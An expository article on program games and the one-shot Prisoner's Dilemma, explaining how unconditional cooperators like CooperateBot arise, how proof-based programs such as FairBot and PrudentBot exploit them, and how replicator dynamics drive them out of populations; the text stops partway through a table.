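# Unconditional cooperators in program games: how they are built, how they are exploited, and when they die out

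## Programs that read their opponents, and one that does not look

In a program game, each player submits a computer program that receives the other program's source code as input and outputs the player's move. A program can therefore cooperate on condition that the other program does too. Economists, logicians and computer scientists study these games because this makes cooperation possible where ordinary game theory rules it out. The simplest cooperative program is an unconditional cooperator, usually called CooperateBot. It ignores its opponent's code and cooperates, even if that code is a single instruction to defect.

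### The dilemma

The underlying game is nearly always the Prisoner's Dilemma. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Prisoner's Dilemma*, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised puzzles with this structure at the RAND Corporation in 1950, and Albert Tucker added the prison story and the name. Two players each choose once, without seeing the other's choice, whether to cooperate (C) or defect (D). A player earns T for defecting against a cooperator, R when both cooperate, P when both defect, and S for cooperating against a defector, with T > R > P > S. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) sets T, R, P and S at 3, 2, 0 and −1. Each cell below gives the row player's payoff first.

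| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **Row defects** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

With these numbers, cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 3. Two cooperators therefore each gain 2, while a player who cooperates with a defector loses 1.

Defection is the dominant strategy because it earns a player 1 more than cooperation whatever the other does. It earns 3 instead of 2 against a cooperator, and 0 instead of −1 against a defector. Mutual defection is also the only Nash equilibrium, the only pair of moves where neither player can gain by switching alone. But both players would prefer mutual cooperation, which gives them 2 each instead of 0. Since they meet only once, neither can punish or reward the other later.

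### Letting the players read each other

The dominance argument varies one player's move while holding the opponent's move fixed. This step fails in a program game because the opponent's move can depend on the program the player submits. Here A(B) denotes the move that program A outputs after reading program B. If one player submits A and the other submits B, their moves are A(B) and B(A). If the first player replaces A with another program A′, the moves become A′(B) and B(A′), so the second player's move may change too.

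A program equilibrium is a pair of programs such that neither player could earn more by submitting a different program against the other's. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, since a player can do no better than defect against a program that always defects, but program games also have equilibria that the original game lacks.

Several people found the first cooperative one independently. R. P. McAfee described it in an unpublished paper of 1984. Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, built on a suggestion by the economist Ken Binmore that game theorists should study players with their own code numbers written on their foreheads, and learned of McAfee's result only as his paper was going to print. Ariel Rubinstein gave the construction again in his 1998 book *Modeling Bounded Rationality*. The term "program equilibrium" comes from Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*,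 who started from John von Neumann's observation that a computer program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. All four used the same program:

```
CliqueBot(opponent):
    if opponent's code is identical to mine:
        return C
    return D
```

If both players submit CliqueBot, the texts match, so both programs cooperate and each player earns 2. If one player submits anything else, the texts differ, so the other player's CliqueBot defects and the player who switched earns at most 0. The pair is therefore a program equilibrium.

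Howard, who called the program MIRROR, imagined a tournament in which five copies of it and five programs that always defect each play every other program once. In his version of the game, mutual cooperation pays 2 and mutual defection pays 1. Each defector scores 1 in each of its nine games, for a total of 9. Each MIRROR scores 2 against each of the four other copies and 1 against each of the five defectors, for a total of 13. Howard also showed that a program can check for its own text by publishing one in BASIC that contains a second copy of its instructions as data and compares the opponent's code with both copies. Tennenholtz extended the idea to all games by showing that programs that compare texts and punish any mismatch can sustain every achievable outcome that gives each player at least what the others cannot stop that player from getting.

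CliqueBot compares only the text of programs, so a few extra spaces in one line will make two programs that behave identically defect against each other. Howard saw this at once and predicted a population of types that cooperate within a type but not across types, though "the differences between types are minute". Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, calls CliqueBot "a poor citizen" for the same reason. A better program would respond to what its opponent does.

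### Four programs

The programs that are standard in most later work come from *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014). Two of these programs ignore their input.

```
CooperateBot(opponent):
    return C

DefectBot(opponent):
    return D
```

The other two search for proofs about the opponent in Peano Arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Because numbers can encode programs and proofs, the theorems of Peano Arithmetic include facts about what a given program outputs.

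```
FairBot(opponent):
    if there is a proof that opponent(FairBot) = C:
        return C
    return D

PrudentBot(opponent):
    if there is a proof that opponent(PrudentBot) = C
       and a proof that opponent(DefectBot) = D:
        return C
    return D
```

A program is exploited when it cooperates while its opponent defects, and it is unexploitable if no opponent can exploit it. FairBot and PrudentBot are both unexploitable if their axioms prove only true statements, because each cooperates only after proving that its opponent will cooperate. CooperateBot always cooperates, so any opponent that defects against it exploits it.

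FairBot cooperates with a copy of itself, though this is much less obvious. Each copy cooperates only if it can prove that the other cooperates. Because each proof seems to depend on the other, it looks as though both searches should fail and both programs should defect. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, reports that all of the dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists he had seen face the question without hints, himself included, got it wrong at first.

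The reason is Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955. It states that if a proof system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true", then it can prove S. The system can therefore prove that its proofs of a statement are reliable only if it can prove the statement anyway, even though one might expect it to prove this for every statement.

Let S be the statement "both FairBots cooperate". Suppose S has a proof. Then each FairBot's search will find a proof that the other cooperates, so both will cooperate and S will be true. This reasoning relies only on the code of the two programs, so Peano Arithmetic can prove "if S is provable, then S is true". By Löb's theorem, it therefore proves S. Both searches find the proof, and both programs return C.

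Two copies of FairBot cooperate, although mutual defection at first looks just as consistent, because FairBot needs a proof to cooperate and defects by default. Duclaux and colleagues study the reverse program, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects. By the same argument with the moves swapped, two copies of that program prove that they will defect, and therefore defect.

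As written, FairBot searches through infinitely many proofs and might never stop. Critch proved that a version with a limit on proof length still cooperates with copies of itself if the limit is large enough. Duclaux and colleagues call this version DupocBot ("defect unless proof of cooperation") and have since verified the result in the proof-checking language Lean. If the limit is too small, the program cannot complete even the short proof that CooperateBot cooperates, so it defects against everyone.

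PrudentBot adds a test of how the opponent treats DefectBot. CooperateBot fails because it cooperates with DefectBot, so PrudentBot defects against it. FairBot and other PrudentBots pass, and the same Löb argument then shows that both sides cooperate. Proving that FairBot defects against DefectBot requires proving that no proof of DefectBot's cooperation exists, which amounts to proving that the axioms of Peano Arithmetic are consistent. Peano Arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, so PrudentBot runs its second search in a slightly stronger system that adds this consistency as an axiom. Barasz and colleagues note that PrudentBot would otherwise fail to cooperate with its own copies. A PrudentBot with a limit on proof length is more delicate than a limited FairBot, and Oesterheld (2022) points to open problems about it in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*.

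When the proof searches are long enough, the four programs play as follows. Each cell gives the row program's move and then the column program's, with the payoffs in the same order.

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | C, C (2, 2) | C, D (−1, 3) | C, C (2, 2) | C, D (−1, 3) |
| **DefectBot** | D, C (3, −1) | D, D (0, 0) | D, D (0, 0) | D, D (0, 0) |
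| **FairBot** | C, C (2, 2) | D, D (0, 0) | C, C (2, 2) | C, C (2, 2) |
| **PrudentBot** | D, C (3, −1) | D, D (0, 0) | C, C (2, 2) | C, C (2, 2) |

CooperateBot and FairBot earn the same against each other and against themselves. Their payoffs differ only against DefectBot and PrudentBot, where CooperateBot earns less. PrudentBot earns at least as much as FairBot against every opponent in the table, and more against CooperateBot, where it earns 3 and FairBot earns 2.

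No program equilibrium pairs CooperateBot with another single program. The best reply to CooperateBot is to defect, which earns 3 and leaves CooperateBot's owner with −1. The owner could have had at least 0 by submitting DefectBot instead. This argument applies to two players who know which program they face, but it does not determine what happens when many programs circulate and most of those CooperateBot meets may be cooperative.

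### Altruism without a motive

Calling CooperateBot an altruist is natural, and harmless as long as the word describes only behaviour. Nakayama's *Mutual Cooperation and Unilateral Altruism in a One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma* defines an altruistic program by its behaviour, as one that cooperates with certain opponents although they are sure to exploit it. CooperateBot goes further and cooperates with every opponent. The definition leaves out why anybody wrote the program. A programmer may have written CooperateBot out of goodwill or by mistake, and its opponents face the same moves either way.

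Altruism as a motive works differently because it changes the payoffs. For a player who values the other's earnings as much as their own, mutual cooperation is worth 4, mutual defection is worth 0, and the outcome is worth 2 if only one side cooperates, whichever side that is. Cooperating gives this player 4 instead of 2 against a cooperator and 2 instead of 0 against a defector, so it dominates and there is no dilemma. Howard makes the same point about relatives who share genes. In a true Prisoner's Dilemma, the payoffs already include everything the players care about, including kindness, and CooperateBot gives up one point of those payoffs every time it plays.

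Barasz and colleagues give a deliberately silly example of unconditional cooperation. Someone with a cold is deciding whether to go out and infect other people. The virus could mutate into something that puts its host in hospital, with a small chance of a larger outbreak, but it almost certainly will not. With suitable payoffs, the two are in a Prisoner's Dilemma and the virus is playing CooperateBot. Hardly anyone would feel bound to repay it by spreading the cold. Whether that judgment also applies to programs that people have written and submitted is disputed, but the example shows that a thing can cooperate unconditionally without any goodwill.

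### From pairs to populations

To ask whether CooperateBot lasts, one needs a rule for how a population of programs changes. The common choice is the replicator equation. Suppose that program i makes up a share xᵢ of the population and that programs meet at random. Let fᵢ be its average payoff over everyone it might meet, and let f̄ be the average payoff in the population as a whole. Then

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ (fᵢ − f̄)

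A program's share grows at a rate equal to what it earns minus what the average program earns. This rule can describe breeding, or players copying whatever seems to be doing well.

In a population that is 90% CooperateBot and 10% DefectBot, a CooperateBot earns 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × (−1) = 1.7 on average, and a DefectBot earns 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 0 = 2.7. The population average is 0.9 × 1.7 + 0.1 × 2.7 = 1.8. Each program's growth rate is its average payoff minus the population average, which is −0.1 for CooperateBot and +0.9 for DefectBot. Over one unit of time, treating the rates as constant, CooperateBot falls from 90% to 81% and DefectBot rises from 10% to 19%.

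A program invades a population if its share grows from a very small starting point. While it is rare, nearly all of its meetings are with the established program, so it invades if it earns more against that program than the established program earns against itself. DefectBot and PrudentBot can both invade a population of CooperateBots, because each earns 3 against CooperateBot, while CooperateBot earns 2 against itself. When only FairBot and CooperateBot are present, both earn 2 in every meeting, so neither has an advantage and their shares change only by chance, which biologists call neutral drift.

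How well CooperateBot does depends heavily on the other programs in the population. If 10% are still DefectBots but the remaining 90% are split equally between CooperateBots and FairBots, CooperateBot earns 1.7 against a population average of 1.71, and its share shrinks at a rate of only 0.01. DefectBot earns 1.35 and shrinks at 0.36, because it earns nothing against FairBots. If PrudentBots replace the FairBots, CooperateBot's earnings drop to 0.35 against an average of 1.305, and its share shrinks at a rate of about 0.96, nearly ten times as fast as with DefectBots alone. DefectBot's share grows slightly.

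Both mixtures consist mostly of programs that cooperate with their own copies, but CooperateBot's share barely falls in one and collapses in the other. Each result covers a single step from a starting point chosen for easy arithmetic. Both also assume that reading an opponent uses no resources and always works, and that programs cannot choose whom they meet. What happens to CooperateBot in such populations over many steps, and when those assumptions fail?

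## How an unconditional cooperator is built, on purpose or by accident

The calculations above all used the same CooperateBot, whose behaviour is obvious from its text. Many other programs also cooperate with everyone. Some are so hard to analyse that FairBot defects against them, and some were written by authors who intended a more selective program.

### One instruction

Writing an unconditional cooperator on purpose takes a single instruction in any language that lets a program output a constant. Unlike CliqueBot and FairBot, the program doesn't need a copy of its own code. It also always halts. Because other programs may run forever, Oesterheld has to assume either that all programs halt or that one that doesn't counts as playing some default move, such as defection. He also points out that FairBot with an unlimited proof search is not strictly a computer program, because no procedure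 can decide whether an arbitrary statement is provable.

The rules of a program game can hardly exclude CooperateBot. Duclaux and colleagues assume throughout that players may submit any constant program, because constant programs represent the moves of the original game. For example, a pair of DefectBots reproduces mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma. A rule that allows DefectBot for this reason also allows CooperateBot.

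### No test finds them all

It makes sense to define an unconditional cooperator by its behaviour, since that is what matters to an opponent. It is any program that returns C against every opponent, however it is written. By Rice's theorem, published in 1953, no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it belongs to this class. The theorem applies to every property of what a program computes, as opposed to how its text looks, unless all programs have the property or none do.

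The argument is short enough to give for this case. Take any computation M and build the following program around it.

```
TimerBot(opponent):
    run M for as many steps as opponent's code has characters
    if M has finished:
        return D
    return C
```

If M runs forever, TimerBot cooperates with everyone. If M finishes after 1,000 steps, TimerBot cooperates with opponents shorter than 1,000 characters and defects against all others. A test that recognised every unconditional cooperator would therefore reveal whether M ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for every M, so the test cannot exist. Admitting only programs that always halt does not help, because TimerBot always halts. Limiting the length of programs would help in principle, because one could then run each program against every possible opponent, but the number of opponents would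 be astronomical.

It can also be hard to prove that an individual program is an unconditional cooperator. One example is a program that defects if Peano Arithmetic contains a proof of a contradiction no longer than the opponent's code, and cooperates otherwise. If Peano Arithmetic is consistent, as nearly everyone believes, this program cooperates with everyone. Peano Arithmetic can prove that the program cooperates with any particular opponent, because there are only finitely many candidate proofs to check. But proving that it cooperates with all opponents would amount to proving that Peano Arithmetic is consistent, which Peano Arithmetic cannot do.

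Designers get around such limits by testing for a narrower property. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, needed a program that could tell whether an opponent's move depended on private random numbers. Rice's theorem rules that out, so their program checks whether the opponent reads those numbers. A similar test works for unconditional cooperators. If a program never reads its opponent's code, uses no random numbers, and returns C in one run, it cooperates with everyone. The test misses unconditional cooperators that do read the code, but it never gives a false positive.

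Cruder shortcuts do give false positives. In AXRP's *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), the interviewer, Daniel Filan, recalls a tournament in which many entrants cooperated if the opponent's code contained a string meaning "I will cooperate with you", and defected otherwise. A program can contain that string and still defect. Filan concedes that the strategy does not quite make sense on reflection, but he thinks such hacks can be better than nothing when a program cannot do much computation.

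FairBot avoids most of this difficulty because it only needs a proof that its opponent cooperates with FairBot, and does not have to determine whether the opponent cooperates with everyone.

### Cooperation that the opponent cannot prove

Even proving that CooperateBot cooperates takes a proof of some length. Write k for FairBot's budget, the largest number of symbols it allows in a proof. Duclaux and colleagues prove that FairBot and CooperateBot cooperate once k is large enough. A single general proof, of some fixed length N, shows that CooperateBot cooperates with FairBot whatever FairBot's budget is. Applying it to a particular k means writing down k, which adds only a few symbols because the length of k grows with its logarithm. So FairBot finds a proof once k exceeds N by a small margin.

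The argument shows that N exists without computing it. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, roughly estimate the length needed for the opposite case, a proof that DefectBot defects. Ten characters are too few, but a billion, or about 200,000 pages, should be ample in any reasonable proof language, and they think a hardworking undergraduate could write the proof out by hand.

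Below the threshold, FairBot exploits CooperateBot, although nobody designed it to exploit cooperators.

Long-winded code raises the threshold. In the system of Duclaux and colleagues, a proof is always at least as long as the sentence it proves, and this sentence has to name the opponent's program. Enough irrelevant code can therefore make a CooperateBot too long for FairBot even to state the sentence it needs to prove. Critch and colleagues call cooperation "legible" if an opponent can verify it within its budget. They note that a FairBot rewards only legible cooperation, so a cooperative program made of "spaghetti code" gets no reward for cooperating.

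A program can also be short and still impossible to verify within a given budget. Duclaux and colleagues use a self-referential program to show that a search may fail without there being any proof of the failure within the same budget. Swapping the two moves in their program, and letting it face any opponent, gives an unconditional cooperator:

```
DiagonalBot(opponent):
    if there is a proof, of at most k symbols,
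       that DiagonalBot(opponent) = C:
        return D
    return C
```

If the search found a proof that DiagonalBot returns C, DiagonalBot would return D, and the proved statement would be false. This is impossible if the axioms prove only true statements. So the search always fails, and DiagonalBot returns C against every opponent, although no proof of at most k symbols shows that it does.

When a FairBot with budget k meets DiagonalBot, it looks for a proof that DiagonalBot(FairBot) = C. That sentence has no proof within k symbols, so FairBot defects. A reader can follow the reasoning in the previous paragraph in under a minute, but it assumes that the axioms prove only truths. FairBot's proof system can prove the part of this assumption it needs, which covers proofs of up to k symbols, but not within FairBot's budget. A FairBot with a much larger budget would find a proof and cooperate,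 since checking every candidate of up to k symbols is a finite task.

DiagonalBot earns much less than CooperateBot when FairBots cannot verify that it cooperates. In a population split equally between CooperateBots and FairBots with an adequate budget, everyone earns 2. If DiagonalBots replace the CooperateBots, and the FairBots have a budget of k, DiagonalBot averages 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0.5, while FairBot averages 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 2 = 2.5. In the earlier mixture of 10% DefectBots, 45% FairBots and 45% unconditional cooperators, the same replacement lowers the cooperators' earnings from 1.7 to 0.35. CooperateBot also earned 0.35 when PrudentBots replaced the FairBots, because PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot just as FairBot defects against a cooperator it cannot verify.

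Replacing proofs with simulation does not remove the problem. The forum post *A failed solution to open-source game theory* describes BudgetBot, which runs its opponent's code for up to one second, copies the resulting move, and defects if time runs out. It cooperates with CooperateBot, which answers immediately, but defects against a program that would have cooperated but needs more than a second to decide. According to the post, any program that must reach a conclusion with limited resources may fail to do so, whatever its method.

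### A scruple that goes wrong

Unconditional cooperators can also come from mistakes. If a game's rules count a program that never halts as cooperating, then a program stuck in an infinite loop is an unconditional cooperator. A subtler mistake, about the meaning of "implies", misled specialists for four years.

Critch and colleagues proposed a program called DIMCID ("defect if my cooperation implies defection from the opponent") to prevent exploitation.

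```
DIMCID(opponent):
    if there is a proof that
       (DIMCID(opponent) = C implies opponent(DIMCID) = D):
        return D
    return C
```

They set DIMCID's behaviour as an exercise, marked it easy, and gave the answer that DIMCID cooperates with CooperateBot and defects against DefectBot. The name suggests this too, because CooperateBot never defects, so it seems that DIMCID's cooperation could not imply any defection by CooperateBot.

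The first half of the answer is wrong, because Duclaux and colleagues proved in 2026 that DIMCID, given a large enough budget, defects against every program. In formal logic, "X implies Y" is true whenever X is false. So if DIMCID defects, the statement "if DIMCID cooperates, the opponent defects" is true whatever the opponent does. A proof that DIMCID defects is therefore also a proof of the condition that makes it defect. Löb's theorem turns this circular reasoning into a valid proof that DIMCID defects, just as it does to prove that two FairBots cooperate. Critch and colleagues had already used a similar argument to show that DIMCID defects against copies of itself, but they did not notice that the argument doesn't depend on the opponent's code.

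Swapping the two moves everywhere in DIMCID produces a program that could be called CIMDIC, "cooperate if my defection implies cooperation from the opponent":

```
CIMDIC(opponent):
    if there is a proof that
       (CIMDIC(opponent) = D implies opponent(CIMDIC) = C):
        return C
    return D
```

This program cooperates with every other program, but a programmer might well write it on purpose because it looks cautious. It appears to defect by default and cooperate only where defection would exploit a cooperator, so one would expect it to cooperate with CooperateBot and defect against DefectBot.

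To prove this, let c be the statement that CIMDIC cooperates with its opponent, and q the statement that the opponent cooperates with CIMDIC. Write □X for "X is provable", the notation that Barasz and colleagues use to describe such programs. CIMDIC's condition is "if not c, then q", which is logically the same as "c or q". Its code therefore says

c ↔ □(c ∨ q)

where ∨ means "or" and ↔ means "exactly when". The proof takes four steps.

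1. If c is true, then "c or q" is true. This is plain logic, so Peano Arithmetic proves it.
2. Any proof of c can therefore be extended by a line or two into a proof of "c or q". In symbols, □c → □(c ∨ q).
3. By the code of CIMDIC, if "c or q" is provable then c is true. Combined with step 2, this gives □c → c, and Peano Arithmetic can prove this too, since it relies only on logic and on the text of the program.
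4. By Löb's theorem, c is therefore provable, and CIMDIC cooperates.

None of these steps uses any fact about q, so the proof also works when the opponent is DefectBot, for which q is false. This result is a corollary drawn here from the theorem about DIMCID, and it also follows from a general symmetry that Duclaux and colleagues proved. Their proof system has one constant for each move, and its axioms require only that one constant equal 0 and the other equal 1, without specifying which. Swapping the two constants throughout a valid proof therefore gives another valid proof of the same length. As a result, swapping the moves in both players' programs also swaps the moves they play. DIMCID defects against everyone, so the program with its moves swapped cooperates with everyone.

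Unlike FairBot, CIMDIC always halts even with an unlimited search, because the proof it looks for always exists. When the search is limited, the budget CIMDIC needs depends on its opponent. If the opponent's program is so long that just naming it would use up the budget, CIMDIC finds no proof and defects. A limited CIMDIC is therefore an unconditional cooperator only towards programs simple enough for its budget, though these could include every program in a tournament with a fixed list of entrants and a generous budget.

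The mistake is small. Critch and colleagues also define CIMCIC, which cooperates if it can prove that its cooperation implies the opponent's. Apart from the program's name, CIMCIC's condition differs from CIMDIC's by one letter.

| Program | What it must prove in order to cooperate | Formula | Move against DefectBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot | The opponent cooperates | c ↔ □q | D |
| CIMCIC | If I cooperate, the opponent cooperates | c ↔ □(c → q) | D |
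| CIMDIC | If I defect, the opponent cooperates | c ↔ □(¬c → q) | C |

CIMCIC is unexploitable because it cooperates only after proving "if I cooperate, the opponent cooperates". When it cooperates, the first half of that statement is true, so the opponent must cooperate too. CIMDIC cooperates after proving "if I defect, the opponent defects". Its cooperation makes the first half of that statement false, so the proof doesn't establish what the opponent will do.

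Other changes to a condition make no difference. The forum post *Is there only one FairBot?* compares the definition used by Barasz and colleagues with two more, by Vladimir Slepnev and James Payor, and finds that all three describe the same program. So we can't reliably judge how differently two programs behave by how different their conditions look. A trial match against DefectBot would expose CIMDIC at once, but running it by searching through every possible proof, though finite, would take impractically long. Duclaux and colleagues therefore establish their outcomes by proving theorems about the programs.

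### Nearly unconditional

Some programs cooperate very widely but are not unconditional cooperators. The best known is CupodBot ("cooperate unless proof of defection"), the reverse of FairBot mentioned earlier.

```
CupodBot(opponent):
    if there is a proof, of at most k symbols,
       that opponent(CupodBot) = D:
        return D
    return C
```

CupodBot defects against its own copies, and FairBot exploits it. According to Critch and colleagues, many readers expect CupodBot to achieve mutual cooperation more easily than FairBot, because it defects only after proving that its opponent will defect. For the same reason, it never exploits anyone.

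Critch and colleagues conjectured this second result but could not prove it. CupodBot and FairBot are mirror images, so they must play opposite moves if the proof checker treats the two moves alike. The symmetry that Duclaux and colleagues built into their proof system guarantees that it does. One program must therefore cooperate while the other defects, and since FairBot never cooperates with a defector, CupodBot is the one that cooperates. This holds for every budget, as long as both programs have the same one.

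With a large budget, CupodBot is far from an altruist. When Duclaux and colleagues matched it against eight programs, including itself, it cooperated with five. It defected against DefectBot, and only FairBot exploited it.

CupodBot becomes an unconditional cooperator if its proof budget is set too low. Critch and colleagues work out what it does against DefectBot when it can read only proofs of up to ten characters. No proof that short exists, so CupodBot cooperates and DefectBot exploits it. CupodBot cooperates with every other opponent for the same reason. Even with a larger budget, an author can exploit CupodBot by padding DefectBot with enough irrelevant code that the proof of defection no longer fits. The padded DefectBot then gets a payoff of 3, whereas a cooperator with unreadable code loses its reward from FairBot.

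Other programs, which Duclaux and colleagues call trolls, cooperate with everyone except one specific opponent. DupocTrollBot defects if its opponent's code exactly matches FairBot's with a particular budget, and cooperates with everything else, including DefectBot. It compares code, not behaviour, so it cooperates with a FairBot that has a slightly different budget. CupodTrollBot does the same with CupodBot as its target.

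If an otherwise unconditional cooperator makes a single exception, it can lose the cooperation of other programs too. CupodTrollBot, whose one exception is CupodBot, always cooperates with FairBot. FairBot cooperates in return only if it can prove this, which means proving that CupodTrollBot's search for a match with CupodBot fails. Both programs' searches have the same budget, and whether a proof of the failure fits within it depends on an open problem.

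The problem is how long a proof must be to show that the system has no contradiction of n symbols or fewer. Harvey Friedman and Pavel Pudlák showed that the proof needs at least n raised to some small positive power symbols, but nobody knows whether about n are enough. Duclaux and colleagues assume by default that the proof does not fit, though they repeat their analysis with the opposite assumption. If it does not fit, FairBot defects and CupodTrollBot earns −1 where CooperateBot would have earned 2. CupodTrollBot does worse because of the way it checks its exception. A direct comparison of the two texts, like the one in CliqueBot, should be much easier to verify.

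### Small doses on purpose

Unconditional cooperation can also be one component of a careful program. Suppose FairBot ran its opponent's code instead of searching for proofs, and copied the resulting move. Two such programs would simulate each other forever and never choose a move. In 2019 Oesterheld proposed a remedy, the ε-grounded FairBot, which cooperates unconditionally with a small probability ε.

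```
GroundedFairBot(opponent):
    with probability ε:
        return C
    return opponent(GroundedFairBot)
```

Each call now ends the chain with probability ε and otherwise starts one more. The chain ends with probability 1 and has 1/ε calls on average, or 20 if ε is 0.05. The last call returns C, the call before it copies that C, and so on back to the start, so two grounded FairBots always cooperate. If the unconditional move were defection instead, the last call would return D and both players would always defect.

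The price appears against DefectBot. The grounded FairBot cooperates with probability ε and copies DefectBot's defection the rest of the time, so it earns

εS + (1 − ε)P = P − ε(P − S)

Against DefectBot, the program loses ε(P − S) per meeting compared with always defecting. With P = 0 and S = −1, this loss is ε. At ε = 0.05, the program therefore loses 0.05 per meeting, while CooperateBot loses 1.

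The probability ε that a grounded FairBot cooperates unconditionally can be surprisingly high before anyone gains by exploiting it. Against a grounded FairBot, a player who submits DefectBot earns εT + (1 − ε)P, which is 3ε with the payoffs used here, while a player who submits another grounded FairBot earns 2. DefectBot therefore earns more only if ε is greater than 2/3. Oesterheld gets the same limit with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, and proves that two grounded FairBots form a program equilibrium for any positive ε up to 2/3.

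With more than two players, the remedy fails. A program that simulates two opponents starts 2(1 − ε) new calls on average, which is more than one whenever ε is below one half. Cooper and colleagues call the result a "hydra of simulations". In their solution, the programs share a sequence of random numbers that fixes in advance how many levels of simulation to run. At the deepest level, each program moves without seeing what its opponents do. A cooperative program therefore again cooperates unconditionally with probability ε.

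Even a small probability ε of unconditional cooperation can lower a program's payoff if the opponent tests for it. PrudentBot requires proof that its opponent defects against DefectBot, and a grounded FairBot does so only with probability 1 − ε. Oesterheld therefore gives PrudentBot a threshold, so that it accepts any opponent that provably defects against DefectBot with at least that probability. With ε at 0.05 and a threshold of 0.9, the two programs cooperate and each earns 2. With a threshold of 0.99, PrudentBot defects and the grounded FairBot cooperates 5% of the time, so on average PrudentBot earns 0.15 and the grounded FairBot earns −0.05.

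## The first view: selection removes unconditional cooperators

The first view is that unconditional cooperators die out. The argument is strongest when DefectBot is the only rival, because CooperateBot is then certain to decline, and quickly. It is weaker when the rival is FairBot, which earns more than CooperateBot only while some other program is defecting.

### No stable pair includes one

A program U that cooperates with every opponent cannot be half of a program equilibrium. This rules out CooperateBot and less obvious unconditional cooperators such as CIMDIC. If the other program cooperates with U, its owner can get 3 instead of 2 by switching to DefectBot. If it defects against U, U's owner can get at least 0 instead of −1 by switching to DefectBot. The proof needs only T > R, P > S and a rule that lets players submit DefectBot. It doesn't apply to a pair of FairBots, because a player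 who switches to DefectBot makes the other FairBot defect, while U would keep cooperating.

The proof covers players who each settle on one program. If they choose at random among several, CooperateBot can be part of an equilibrium. Duclaux and colleagues found an example when they worked out the equilibria of a library of eight programs. Two of these, OBot and EBot, simulate their opponents. OBot cooperates with opponents that cooperate with both CooperateBot and DefectBot. EBot cooperates with opponents that defect against DefectBot and cooperate with either CooperateBot or EBot. In the equilibrium, both players mix CooperateBot, OBot and EBot, and each earns 1.5 on average. The payoffs fix the proportions at one half, one third and one sixth, respectively. A player would gain nothing by switching to DefectBot, which would earn 3 against CooperateBot and nothing against the other two, also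 averaging 1.5. But this equilibrium seems hard to reach, since none of the populations that Duclaux and colleagues simulated from random starting points settled there.

CooperateBot is not a dominated choice either. Defection dominates cooperation as a move, but no other program earns at least as much as CooperateBot against every opponent. Barasz and colleagues point out that a program can reward or punish any feature of its opponent's code. Against a program that cooperates only with the exact text of CooperateBot, CooperateBot's owner earns 2 and the owner of any other program earns at most 0.

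Barasz and colleagues doubt that such opponents matter in practice. Their example is TrollBot, which cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot, and they would not expect to find one "arising naturally". But OBot, which Duclaux and colleagues took from a 2013 tournament, behaves similarly. Against OBot, CooperateBot earns 2 and none of the other seven programs in the library earns more than 0, so a player who expected to face OBot should submit CooperateBot. The pair would still not be an equilibrium, because OBot's owner could earn 3 by switching to DefectBot.

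So the equilibrium argument shows that CooperateBot is unstable between two players who know each other's programs, but not that submitting it is always a mistake. Whether it disappears from a population depends on its average payoff.

### Against DefectBot alone

Suppose CooperateBot makes up a share x of the population and DefectBot the remaining 1 − x. With random meetings, their average payoffs are

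CooperateBot: 2x − (1 − x) = 3x − 1

DefectBot: 3x + 0 × (1 − x) = 3x

DefectBot earns exactly 1 more at every value of x, because defecting pays 1 more against either opponent. The population average is x(3x − 1) + (1 − x)3x = 2x, and the replicator equation becomes

dx/dt = x(3x − 1 − 2x) = −x(1 − x)

The ratio of CooperateBots to DefectBots, x/(1 − x), is easier to follow because it shrinks by a factor of e (about 2.72) in each unit of time. If CooperateBot starts at 99% of the population, the ratio starts at 99 and falls to 1 after ln 99, or about 4.6, time units and to 1/99 after about 9.2. CooperateBot's share falls slowly at first and is still 93% after two time units. In the equation it never quite reaches zero, but in a population of 1,000 it would amount to less than one program after about 11.5 time units.

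Both programs' payoffs fall as DefectBot spreads. When CooperateBot's share drops from 99% to 1%, the average payoff, 2x, falls from 1.98 to 0.02, and DefectBot's own payoff falls from 2.97 to 0.03. These losses don't slow DefectBot's spread, because a program's growth depends on how its payoff compares with the average, and DefectBot's payoff is always above it.

Making cooperation more valuable to the recipient does not slow the decline either. If cooperating gave the other player 30 instead of 3, both programs would collect 30 from every CooperateBot they met, and DefectBot would still be ahead by 1. The speed of the decline depends only on how much a player gives up by cooperating.

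### Against FairBot, while defectors remain

DefectBot eliminates CooperateBot but also ruins the population. A more interesting possibility is that CooperateBot loses to a program that cooperates nearly as much. Let the shares of CooperateBot, FairBot and DefectBot be x, y and d. Their average payoffs, if FairBot can verify everything it needs to, are

CooperateBot: 2(x + y) − d

FairBot: 2(x + y)

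DefectBot: 3x

FairBot earns d more than CooperateBot, where d is the share of defectors. In the earlier mixture of 45% CooperateBots, 45% FairBots and 10% DefectBots, FairBot earned 1.8 and CooperateBot earned 1.7.

Under the replicator equation, the ratio of two programs changes at a rate equal to the difference between their payoffs. The population average drops out, because it affects both alike. The ratio of CooperateBot to FairBot at time t is therefore

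x(t)/y(t) = x(0)/y(0) × exp(−∫d dt)

where the integral adds up the share of defectors from time 0 to time t. The order of events doesn't matter. Ten time units with 1% defectors reduce the ratio exactly as much as one time unit with 10%.

| Rival | CooperateBot's payoff deficit | Time for the ratio to halve |
|---|---|---|
| DefectBot | 1 | 0.69 |
| FairBot, with 10% defectors | 0.1 | 6.9 |
| FairBot, with 1% defectors | 0.01 | 69 |
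| FairBot, with 0.1% defectors | 0.001 | 693 |
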